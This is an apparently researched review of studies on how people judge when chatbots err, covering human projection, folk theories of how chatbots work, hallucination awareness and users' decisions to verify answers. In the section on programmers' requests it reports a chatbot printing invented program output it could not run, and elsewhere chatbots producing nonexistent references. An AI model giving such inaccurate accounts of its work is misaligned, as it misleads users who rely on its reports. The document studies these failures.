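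In a further test, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its result on another problem, and estimated again. In the regression, success on a very hard problem raised their estimates about 13 points more than success on a very easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered them about five points more than failure on a hard one. The problem they were predicting was always hard, so this test didn't directly measure what people infer about easy tasks from success on hard ones.

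People also judge an AI more harshly for errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions. The first three answers were useful and the last two useless. For one group, the useless answers misunderstood the question in ways a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger errors, such as advice on brands of baby food in reply to the same question. Trust fell 75% further in the second group, and 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the first group. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people likewise took about 12 more points off an AI's rating for missing someone near the tracks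 if a human would easily have seen them.

A new user knows little about how a chatbot works, so human performance is a reasonable starting point for judging it, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Experts can make the same assumption. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers who use language models to simulate survey participants may expect the models to generalise to related tasks as people do.

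### Are easy tasks safe?

How hard a task is for people gives users some guide to whether a chatbot will get it right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. The models generally made more errors on tasks that people expect to be hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found no such link, probably because their problems all came from school mathematics, while Zhou and colleagues included sums with 100-digit numbers.

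But none of these models had a range of easy tasks it could do without errors. GPT-4 came close on easy science questions, but elsewhere it improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest tasks right. People who checked the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, even on easy tasks, except for simple sums and anagrams, which are easy to check.

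Those results are now dated, since the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but the examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such failures were.

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), leading models are almost perfect at grade-school mathematics and generating code. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, the top five models lost only 231 answer points over 11,250 responses. Users who assume a leading chatbot can do school arithmetic will now nearly always be right.

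On other tasks, models still do far worse than people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. The models tended to solve different problems, so experience with one is a poor guide to another. These problems cover only one kind of ability, so they don't show how often everyday users run into such gaps.

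Chatbots' performance also varies within a single subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to estimate probabilities from data about individuals and found that accuracy varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset. So if a chatbot predicts one thing well about a group of patients, a user can't assume that it will predict another equally well.

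Small changes to a task can also make a chatbot less reliable. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 met word-count requirements 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% under a stricter measure of reliability across similar prompts. The score for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added irrelevant information to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy, so asking a chatbot to rate a task's difficulty may not help much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and how well AI agents coped with variations of it, so users cannot assume that only hard tasks are sensitive to such changes.

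### Ten right answers and a wrong conclusion

Suppose a statistician gives a chatbot ten hard statistics problems and confirms that all ten answers are right. She then uploads a line drawing and asks how many separate regions it contains. Counting regions looks much easier, so she expects the answer to be right.

Her reasoning can be written out with invented figures. She assumes that the chatbot is either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong one would solve 95% of hard statistics problems and 99% of simple counting tasks, and a weak one would solve 50% and 90%. After ten right answers,

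probability that it is strong = 0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 99.8%

She therefore gives it about a 99% chance of counting the regions correctly, up from 94.5% before she tried the statistics problems. But suppose this chatbot counts regions correctly only 40% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did in *An Exam for Active Observers* (two right out of five). Her estimate would then be about 59 percentage points too high.

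Her arithmetic was correct, but she wrongly assumed that the same ability lies behind both tasks. Solving statistics problems and keeping track of shapes in a picture can depend on different abilities. If she had treated them as separate, and thought the chatbot equally likely to be good at pictures (99% right) or poor at them (40% right), she would have given it about a 70% chance of getting the picture question right. No number of statistics answers would have changed that figure, and at 70% she might well have counted the regions herself.

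The same assumption can also make her trust the chatbot too little. If she notices the miscount, she may start to doubt its statistics answers, even though all ten were right.

### Whether practice and training help

In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study by Vafa and colleagues, Rambachan suggests that people may get better at these guesses simply by using language models more. The study can't test this, because respondents saw only one answer before each new estimate.

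Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants more practice: in each of 60 rounds, they saw a mathematics problem, assigned it to a person or an AI, and learned whether the one they chose had solved it. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best plan was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. Afterwards, participants chose either a person or the AI to solve a final set of easy problems, and did the same for a final set of hard ones.

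Among participants who had worked with Morgan, an AI the researchers presented in human terms, 55% chose the best plan, which was to give it only one kind of problem, and 34% gave it both kinds. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave it both kinds. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects fully never settles on using an AI for only one kind of task, because they take success on one kind to imply success on the other. Most participants did settle on this, so full projection can't describe most of them. But a third of those who worked with Morgan still overused it after 60 rounds with feedback.

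These results come from only 117 people, who saw the problems labeled as grade-school or high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people without those labels, the black-box presentation also reduced overuse, but it didn't lead more people to choose the best plan. People seem to benefit from knowing which results belong together as well as from seeing them, but chatbot users seldom get such labels.

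Other evidence suggests that people are slow to give up the idea that an AI has a single general ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes asking programmers to estimate a model's success rate on various prompts, to find out whether they see it as equally reliable across tasks. The paper predicts that more experienced users will see the model's reliability as more uneven, but this has not yet been tested.

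Teaching people about a model's weaknesses has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people taught about patterns in a model's failures became better at predicting failures in ten subjects and worse in four. If the teaching had no effect and each subject were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The study's measure is still useful because it directly tests whether people can predict errors.

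### What experience would have to contain

Users would first need to find out whether a chatbot's answers were right, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an adviser's record only when they saw the correct answers. But even with perfect feedback on hard statistics problems, users would learn little about how well the chatbot handles pictures. They also need feedback on tasks that seem too easy to be worth checking, where they are least likely to collect it.

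Users also have to check more answers when a chatbot's ability varies between tasks. If 2% of answers contain an error, a user needs to check 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Those 149 checks would be enough for every task if success on one carried over to the others, but ten kinds of task that drew on unrelated abilities would require 1,490, and the company would have to leave the model unchanged while the user made them.

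Users could check an AI's work far less if they knew which tasks draw on the same abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) suggests that this is possible in principle. It rated the demands of tasks on 18 scales, using descriptions that people can understand and apply. A statistical model could use these ratings to predict an AI's success on new tasks, including unfamiliar kinds. An AI's failures are therefore less random than they may look to someone who sorts tasks only into easy and hard.

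Few people will rate their questions on 18 scales, but most can vary their tests more simply. The statistician could give the chatbot a few drawings whose regions she has already counted, then change the number of shapes or the wording of the question. If the chatbot miscounts several, she will have evidence that it is unreliable at reading pictures, which she could not have got by testing it on statistics problems.

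## What frequent users believe about where chatbots fail

What people test depends on how they think the system works. The statistician would be unlikely to test a chatbot on simple drawings unless she suspected that it might misread them. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers will worry about obscure facts and recent news, but probably not about counting. Researchers call this kind of informal explanation a folk theory. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the person who holds it, so computer scientists can have folk theories too.

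*How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes how quickly and easily people form beliefs about what a chatbot knows and can do. Many users may therefore form these beliefs before they have seen many errors, and then use them to explain the errors they do see.

### Magic, search and word prediction

In 2023, Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots and asked them to draw how the system produces a reply (*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, 2024). The study was about privacy, but the drawings also suggest what kinds of errors these users would expect.

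Four of the 19 users had almost no explanation of how chatbots produce answers. One called the process "some kinds of magic", and another said she just used it and had never thought about it. Users like these have no particular reason to doubt one answer more than another, but they also have no wrong theory to unlearn. Someone who has caught three invented references can learn to check references without knowing why a chatbot invents them.

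Eight people thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. People who believe this will expect an answer to be missing when nobody has written about the subject, outdated when the database is old, and wrong when the source is wrong. All of these failures happen. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) traces hallucinations to four causes: the limits of a model's knowledge, flaws in its data, the way it generates text, and training goals that don't match what users want. The search theory roughly covers the first two but leaves out the others.

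That omission matters because a language model can invent a court case, with names and a date, where a search engine would find nothing. Those details suggest a real source to someone who thinks the chatbot is searching. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues gave this reason for not checking: "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources".

The belief that chatbots look up their answers is closer to the truth now that many of them search the web. But a chatbot can find a real page and still misreport it. A user who thinks of the chatbot's answers as search results will probably ask whether the source is reliable before asking whether it says what the chatbot claims.

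Six people in the interviews described the remaining theory, that a model generates each word in turn, based on the user's request and the words so far. Zhang and colleagues called this the "stochastic parrot" theory, after a phrase that critics of language models made popular. Of the three theories, it most accurately describes how language models produce text. It explains why a false answer can be as well written as a true one, and why the same question can get different answers on different days.

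The belief that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" doesn't help users much in deciding what to check, because the model produces right and wrong answers in the same way. It can also make people expect too many failures. Lin argues that the slogan confuses how developers first train a model with what the finished product can do. After that first stage, companies train the model further on instructions and human preferences, and often connect it to search engines, databases or other software. Someone who assumes that a text predictor can't do arithmetic will waste time checking sums, since leading models now get nearly all grade-school mathematics right.

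### Treating the chatbot as a person

Many people also describe chatbots in human terms, whatever they believe about how chatbots work. In *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, interviewees in the United States and India lacked words for how chatbots process information, so they used human ones such as "thinking". Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) went further and saw flattering or authoritative replies as the system's attempts to persuade them.

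Thinking of a chatbot as a person helps users guard against some of its failures. Models tend to defer to users who are wrong, and people know from dealing with flatterers to discount a chatbot's praise. But thinking this way also encourages what Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection, so people overlook mistakes that no competent person would make, such as miscounting the regions in a simple drawing.

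A chatbot's explanation of its own output can seem more reliable than it is. When a colleague explains why they wrote code a certain way, the explanation usually has something to do with what they were thinking. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) describes a developer who asked a model why it had suggested some code and was confident that the answer would reflect its actual reasoning. But a model can give a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the code, and it can also be wrong about what the code does.

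### How people arrive at their theories

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. They sort the participants' theories into three areas: how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", comparing chatbots with familiar objects, and drawing conclusions from their own use. The theories then shaped how they used chatbots.

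Only the last of those methods depends on experience with a chatbot, and even that can mislead people. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better during a conversation and concluded that the model was adapting to her personally. Another was reluctant to share her account in case other people's messages spoiled the model for her.

They may well have noticed something real, but it has a simpler explanation. The model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so later answers can take account of them. As Lin explains, using a model doesn't change it. Some products also store notes about the user and add them to later conversations, which makes it even harder to tell from use alone what a chatbot remembers.

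A user who corrects a false date and sees the chatbot accept the correction may assume the error is gone for good. If the product hasn't stored the correction, the chatbot can repeat the false date in the next conversation. The term "machine learning" could easily encourage this assumption, since it sounds as though the machine learns from whoever is talking to it.

Focus groups are a good way to find out how people form theories about where chatbots fail. Li and colleagues' study does not measure whether people with one theory anticipate errors better than people with another.

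### Do theories improve with use?

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, exposed 20 people to nonsensical replies while they used ChatGPT 3.5, then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or had used language models consistently took these replies as errors, while novices took them as the model acting on its own. The replies also abruptly changed how people saw ChatGPT, from polite and soothing to an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile.

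Calling a nonsensical reply an error is clearly the better interpretation, and it has practical value. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as showing that people who see the reply as an error go back to treating the chatbot as a machine and carry on, while novices have no way to make sense of what happened. But the result is limited evidence about ordinary errors, because everyone in the study could see that something had gone wrong, whereas a plausible wrong answer has no obvious sign of error.

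The study also can't show that use taught people this interpretation, because the more sophisticated group included people who had learned it in a computer science course. Novices who find a chatbot unsettling may also stop using it, which would leave the calmer people as the experienced users.

Zhang and colleagues report how often each interviewee used chatbots, which allows another rough comparison. They didn't analyse the theories by frequency of use, but the counts can be worked out from what they report.

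| Theory of how replies come about | Daily users | Less frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | 0 |
| Super searcher | 1 | 7 |
| Word prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Not classified | 0 | 1 |

All four people with the "magic" theory used chatbots every day. One of them said he couldn't imagine doing his work without ChatGPT. All six who described word prediction had technical backgrounds, and half of them used chatbots less than daily. A sample of 19 people is too small to generalize from, but it does show that someone can use a chatbot every day and still have hardly any idea how it works. In this group, an accurate theory was more closely associated with a technical background than with frequent use, although three other people with technical backgrounds described search or magic.

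Having no theory of why chatbots fail may not matter much for trust. The daily users without one may still have learned from experience which answers to doubt, though the interviews didn't test whether they had.

### Knowing about hallucinations

Of the 187 respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey who used language models, 82% were familiar with hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. In the same group, 68% said they had come across one themselves, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure.

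Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. This is worrying because people can only remember the hallucinations they caught, and badly written ones are the easiest to catch, so they may conclude that wrong answers generally look wrong. One respondent checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear", which is a reasonable way to save effort but will miss a well-written falsehood on an unfamiliar subject. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition as one sign of a possible error, especially when checking isn't feasible, but warn that it can make people too confident.

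Some respondents' trust depended on how much was at stake. One said they trusted the information 100% if it was fine to be wrong, but more like 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. These figures make more sense as a description of how willing the person is to accept an answer unchecked than as estimates of accuracy, since a chatbot doesn't become less accurate because the answer is for a university essay. High stakes are a good reason to check, but they don't help anyone tell which of two equally important answers is wrong.

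The respondents who said they always verify, yet accepted summaries uncritically, may also have been following a theory. If they thought that hallucinating means making up facts from memory, they might have seen little risk in a summary of text they had given the chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues mention a coworker who similarly believed that uploading a data file to a university chatbot would prevent hallucinations about the data. Ryser and colleagues treat the respondents' behavior as a contradiction, which it may be.

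This is partly true. A model given the document doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, so it should invent less. But it can still leave out an important condition or attach a finding to the wrong group. A reader who checks facts but not summaries will miss these errors, and Park and colleagues found that omissions are especially hard to notice.

Ryser and colleagues don't say how many people made this exception for summaries. They also didn't compare daily users with occasional ones, so their results can't show whether frequent users know more about hallucinations or handle them better.

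### What programmers asked of a chatbot that could only write text

People may describe a theory in an interview but not follow it in practice. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for signs of mistaken beliefs in real conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and couldn't open web pages, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations.

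The researchers sampled 500 conversations involving the programming language Python and excluded 92 that were mostly not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, or about one in eight, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have misunderstood what the chatbot could do. The table lists the most common kinds of request, and one conversation could contain several.

| What the user asked for | Conversations |
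|---|---|
| Information from a web page, or code that depended on how the page was built | 20 |
| Checks on code that may require running it | 14 |
| The value of an algebraic expression | 7 |
| Running a program or reporting its output | 4 |
| Something from an earlier conversation | 4 |

One user gave the chatbot a link to a set of medical images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one without having seen how the files were organised. Another user wanted code to collect data from a list of films on IMDb, and the chatbot guessed how the page was built. If such a program fails, a user who thinks the chatbot has read the page will probably look for a mistake in the programming, when the problem may be that the chatbot guessed about the data.

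When debugging, some users asked the chatbot to remove every error from a program, or asked whether the program would work. A chatbot can find some errors, such as a missing bracket, by reading the code. But a program may also fail because the user's computer lacks a library (a package of ready-made code) or because a data file contains an unexpected blank, and nobody can see either problem from the program alone. One user asked for help with an error message but didn't include the program that produced it.

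The chatbot's replies sometimes encouraged these beliefs. In one conversation it printed what looked like the output of a program, although it couldn't run programs and nobody had asked for output. In another it explained why a program "is not running", and the user asked whether the chatbot had called the function to make it run. A person who sees such replies every day accumulates apparent evidence that the chatbot tests its code. Experience would then strengthen a false belief that matters when deciding whether to run the tests oneself.

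O'Brien and colleagues caution that someone who writes "remove all errors" may only be hoping for a better answer, and that someone who pastes in a link may be trying out what the chatbot can do. Many users supplied error messages, which suggests that they didn't expect the chatbot to produce these itself. When three more members of the team labelled a sample of the conversations, they agreed modestly with the original labels. The users were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare beginners with people who had used chatbots for a year.

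Its method also detects some beliefs more easily than others. A pasted link is easy to spot, but the mistaken belief that a longer prompt always gives a better answer leaves no such trace. The researchers found little evidence of mistaken beliefs about language models themselves, as opposed to the features of this chatbot, but that could be because such beliefs seldom show in what people type.

Many of the same requests would be reasonable today. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code as an option for paying subscribers, and it later made the tool a default feature. Whether a user is right to expect a chatbot to run code therefore depends on the product, the date and sometimes the subscription.

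### Researchers checking answers in their own work

Academic researchers should be good at judging when to trust chatbots, since checking sources is part of their job. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them work with chatbots for half an hour each on tasks they had already planned to do. Participants chose their own tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and thought aloud as they worked. They didn't know the study was about verification. Twelve rated their expertise with language models at 4 or 5 out of 5, and nine said outright that they didn't trust the models.

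Several participants had learned from experience that chatbots invent references. Some copied titles into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed. One checked that a project the chatbot named was real because, she explained, a model might just be stringing words together from statistics. This was a sensible check, and the suspicion behind it was justified. One participant asked for sources three times and received perfectly formatted academic references that didn't exist.

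But a paper can exist without supporting the claim a chatbot attaches to it. Participants found sources whose titles fitted their question but whose contents did not. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance", and they found that chatbots strengthened it by repeating the user's request in the first paragraph. One participant, who rated his expertise 5 out of 5, wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The reply began by mentioning storytelling and then listed papers on other topics, so checking only that the papers existed would not have revealed the problem. He noticed it only after a later reply also missed the point, and at first he suspected his own wording.

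The same man rejected a paper because the search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a type of paper he didn't want. Fact-checking an answer before using it doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the user has already rejected the paper that would have revealed it.

Another participant had received inaccurate quotations before, so she checked one. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the source, decided it was correct, and didn't check the next two. She had learned from experience to look for made-up wording, but a quotation that joins two sentences into one is also inaccurate. And one quotation passing her check was very little evidence about the others.

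Participants' prior knowledge made a large difference to what they checked. When they had already read a paper, they checked parts of the chatbot's summary that clashed with what they remembered, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant assumed a method she had never heard of was useful. So people were most likely to notice errors where they needed the chatbot least, and their general belief that chatbots are unreliable didn't make up for the missing knowledge.

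Visani Scozzi and colleagues report that even expert users had misconceptions about how these systems work and seemed unaware of them. The study is good evidence of how careful people can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do. The 16 participants thought aloud, which reveals deliberate decisions better than quick ones, so the researchers will have missed many moments when someone simply accepted a sentence. They also didn't mark every answer as right or wrong, so we don't know what share of the errors the participants caught.

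### From knowing about errors to predicting them

To decide which answers to check, users need to know more than how often a chatbot is wrong. Their theory of where it fails is useful only if it helps them identify answers that are more likely than the rest to be wrong.

For a simple rule that marks some answers as doubtful and leaves the others alone, discrimination depends on two figures. Let h be the share of wrong answers that the rule marks, and f the share of right answers that it marks by mistake. A randomly chosen wrong answer is the more doubtful of a pair when the rule marks it and not the right one, which has probability h(1 − f). Counting ties as half,

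AUC = h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = (1 + h − f) / 2

A rule that marks everything has h = f = 1, and one that marks nothing has h = f = 0. Both give an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chatbot answers, 15 are wrong. Four contain outdated facts, nine contain invented details and two contain arithmetic errors. One user believes the search theory and doubts the 20 answers about recent events, which include the four outdated ones. Another user has no theory but has learned to doubt references, quotations and exact figures, and so doubts 25 answers, including the nine with invented details.

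| What the user doubts | Answers checked | Errors found | h | f | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally | 100 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Recent events | 20 | 4 | 27% | 19% | 0.54 |
| References, quotations and exact figures | 25 | 9 | 60% | 19% | 0.71 |

The search theorist finds four errors in 20 checks, where random checking would find three on average. The user with no theory finds nine in 25, where random checking would find fewer than four. Someone who could explain word prediction perfectly but drew no conclusion from it would be in the first row. So a better understanding of how a chatbot works doesn't necessarily make someone better at finding its mistakes. The useful rule could also stop working if the chatbot began to search the web and misreport real sources instead of inventing them.

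Testing real users in this way would mean asking them to predict a model's failures and comparing their predictions with its results. Dreyfuss and Raux, Vafa and colleagues, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* did versions of this, but their main results are for participants in general and don't show whether months of use make people better at predicting failures. In the studies of folk theories covered here, researchers asked people what they believe or watched them work, but didn't score predictions of failure.

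ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reports on an early study in which 12 participants judged ChatGPT's answers and noticed errors only when they were obvious. Seven said that logical, insightful explanations or easy-to-read solutions had made wrong answers convincing. The study tested whether people could spot an error after reading an answer, which is a different skill from knowing beforehand which questions a chatbot is likely to get wrong. In the interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people used ChatGPT on questions with known answers and were asked how confident they were in the result and how they thought ChatGPT generates responses. With enough participants, questions like these could show whether people with a particular theory of how ChatGPT works are better at judging its answers.

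A study of this question would need to include people with different amounts of experience. Researchers could give new and long-standing users in the same profession a hundred questions from their own field and ask, before anyone sees an answer, how likely the chatbot is to get each one right. They could then run the chatbot on all hundred questions and calculate each participant's AUC, which measures how well their estimates separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Researchers could repeat the test six months later with the same people, the same model and new questions. This would show whether participants had learned to predict which questions the chatbot gets wrong, or only that it sometimes makes mistakes.

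## Confidence in the AI and the decision to check

Users benefit from predicting which answers a chatbot will get wrong only if they act on the prediction. Someone may suspect that a reference is invented and still paste it into a report because the deadline is in ten minutes. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, how long the check takes and whether the user would recognise the error.

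A simple rule combines these considerations. Let q be the chance, in the user's view, that an answer is wrong, r the share of errors a check would reveal, L the cost of an error that slips through, and K the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

q × r × L > K

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes two hours to fix. A user who wants to save time should then check if they think the chance of an error (q) is above 5 / (0.8 × 120), or about 5%. They should check if they think the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but not if they think it is right 98% of the time. Confidence in the AI makes checking less attractive by lowering q, while skill at judging its answers makes checking more attractive by raising the share of errors caught (r). Months of use could increase both confidence and skill.

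### What 319 workers said about their own tasks

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. They asked each person for three real examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output. They also said whether they had done any critical thinking, and reported doing so in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

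The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic model. If p is the chance that a participant reports critical thinking on a task, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + β₁ × confidence in AI + β₂ × confidence in self + β₃ × confidence in evaluating + other factors

Each participant had a separate baseline, because three examples from one person are likely to resemble each other. The odds ratios below were calculated by raising e to the power of each published coefficient. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when the corresponding rating rises by one point and everything else stays the same.

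| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | −0.69 | 0.50 | below .001 |
| Confidence in oneself | 0.26 | 1.30 | .026 |
| Confidence in evaluating output | 0.31 | 1.36 | .046 |
| General tendency to reflect on work | 0.52 | 1.68 | below .001 |
| General trust in generative AI | −0.01 | 0.99 | .967 |

(For the last two rows, the odds ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, not one point.)

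One more point of confidence in the AI therefore halves the odds of critical thinking, which lowers the chance by less than half. For a participant with a 60% chance, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the chance falls to 43%.

Confidence in oneself and confidence in evaluating the output both went with more critical thinking, though the evidence for these links is weaker. If months of use raised all three confidence ratings by one point, the coefficients would sum to −0.12, and the chance of critical thinking would fall only from 60% to 57%. So the model doesn't imply that experienced users think much less critically. Whether they do would depend on which kind of confidence grows fastest, and the model didn't include how long people had used AI.

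General trust in AI made no difference to whether people reported thinking critically. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task already captured any effect of trust. A worker can trust AI in general and still doubt it on tax law, so surveys that measure only general trust may reveal little about when people check its answers.

### Critical thinking is broader than checking

The 59% includes more than verification. When participants described what they had done, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking references the AI had given. But 30 counted writing or revising a prompt, and 45 counted adjusting the style. A nurse who compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines could have found a dangerous error, whereas a woman who carefully described the artwork she wanted for her website wasn't checking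 whether anything was true. The researchers had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped them recognise it but may have encouraged them to report it.

Their reasons for not thinking critically fit the rule above fairly well. Fifty-five participants mentioned tasks too trivial to matter, and 44 mentioned lack of time. One of the 44 worked in sales and risked losing their job by missing a daily quota. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject. The largest group, 83 people, trusted or relied on the AI. Some had learned to do so from experience, like the participant who wrote that with simple facts "ChatGPT usually gives good answers". That may be true, but people who hadn't noticed its errors would write the same thing.

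All of this evidence is self-reported and comes from a single survey. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused spending less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the result. Even with separate baselines, the analysis doesn't compare each person only with themselves, so the coefficient for confidence in the AI mixes two patterns: people thinking harder about the tasks on which they doubt it, and doubtful people thinking harder about everything.

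The most important gap is that nobody recorded whether the AI was right. A worker might be very confident in an AI's grammar, where it makes a mistake in 1% of answers, and less confident in its case law, where it makes a mistake in 20%. She would be right to check only the case law, but doing so would contribute to the negative coefficient. A colleague with the same confidence who checked the same way would contribute just as much, even if her AI were bad at both. Less checking may therefore have been justified, careless or some of each.

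Lee and colleagues reply that people who check only when the stakes are high may lose the skill through lack of practice. Research on automation gives some support for that worry. But their survey can't test it, because that would require measuring people's skill at two different times, and the survey didn't measure it at all.

### When researchers knew which answers were wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) describe an experiment that supplies some of what the survey lacked. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

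Most participants either always checked or never did. For each of the six questions, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never opened one on any question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants in general were more likely to look elsewhere when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when its answer was wrong.

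The questions were hard to judge because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict. Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers also measured trust after the task, so what happened during it may have affected the ratings.

Regular chatbot users in this experiment had higher trust (a correlation of .33) and higher chatbot literacy (.41). The experiment measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with a list of AI terms. When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher trust did worse and those with higher chatbot literacy did better, by similar amounts. If regular use increases both, the two effects could largely cancel out. Yazan and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they left frequency of use out of their models of checking and accuracy.

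### Trusting AI and expecting it to make mistakes

People can know that chatbots make mistakes and still trust them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, using a sample that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

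The researchers also asked people to say in their own words whether they check the results, and why. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, while 216 (24%) said they check rarely or never. 117 people said they always check, and another 250 just said yes, which could mean they check often or seldom. Another 99 said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

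Experience had led people to opposite habits. One respondent always checked the chatbot's answers after it had given them references that didn't exist. Another had checked at first, but after long use had become "more trusting of its responses". Both may have drawn a fair conclusion from what they had seen, but only the one who still checks is likely to notice if the chatbot changes.

Kelley and colleagues then estimated which people were more likely to have high trust in the results and which were more likely to think that AI makes mistakes often or very often. The table shows some of their odds ratios. A value above 1 means the group was more likely to hold the view than its comparison group.

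| Group | High trust in results | Belief in frequent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for personal tasks only, compared with non-users | 2.30 | 0.71 (not significant) |
| Use AI for work and personal tasks, compared with non-users | 1.49 (not significant) | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Very familiar with AI, compared with unfamiliar | 2.34 | 2.64 |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with unconcerned | 0.26 | 4.55 |

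Using AI made no significant difference to whether people expected it to make frequent mistakes. People may still learn about mistakes from use, because the model also controlled for how useful they thought AI was, and those who found it useful were less likely to expect frequent mistakes. If using AI persuades someone that it is useful, the model attributes any resulting change in their expectations to perceived usefulness rather than use. Still, the raw shares of users and non-users who expected mistakes were also fairly similar.

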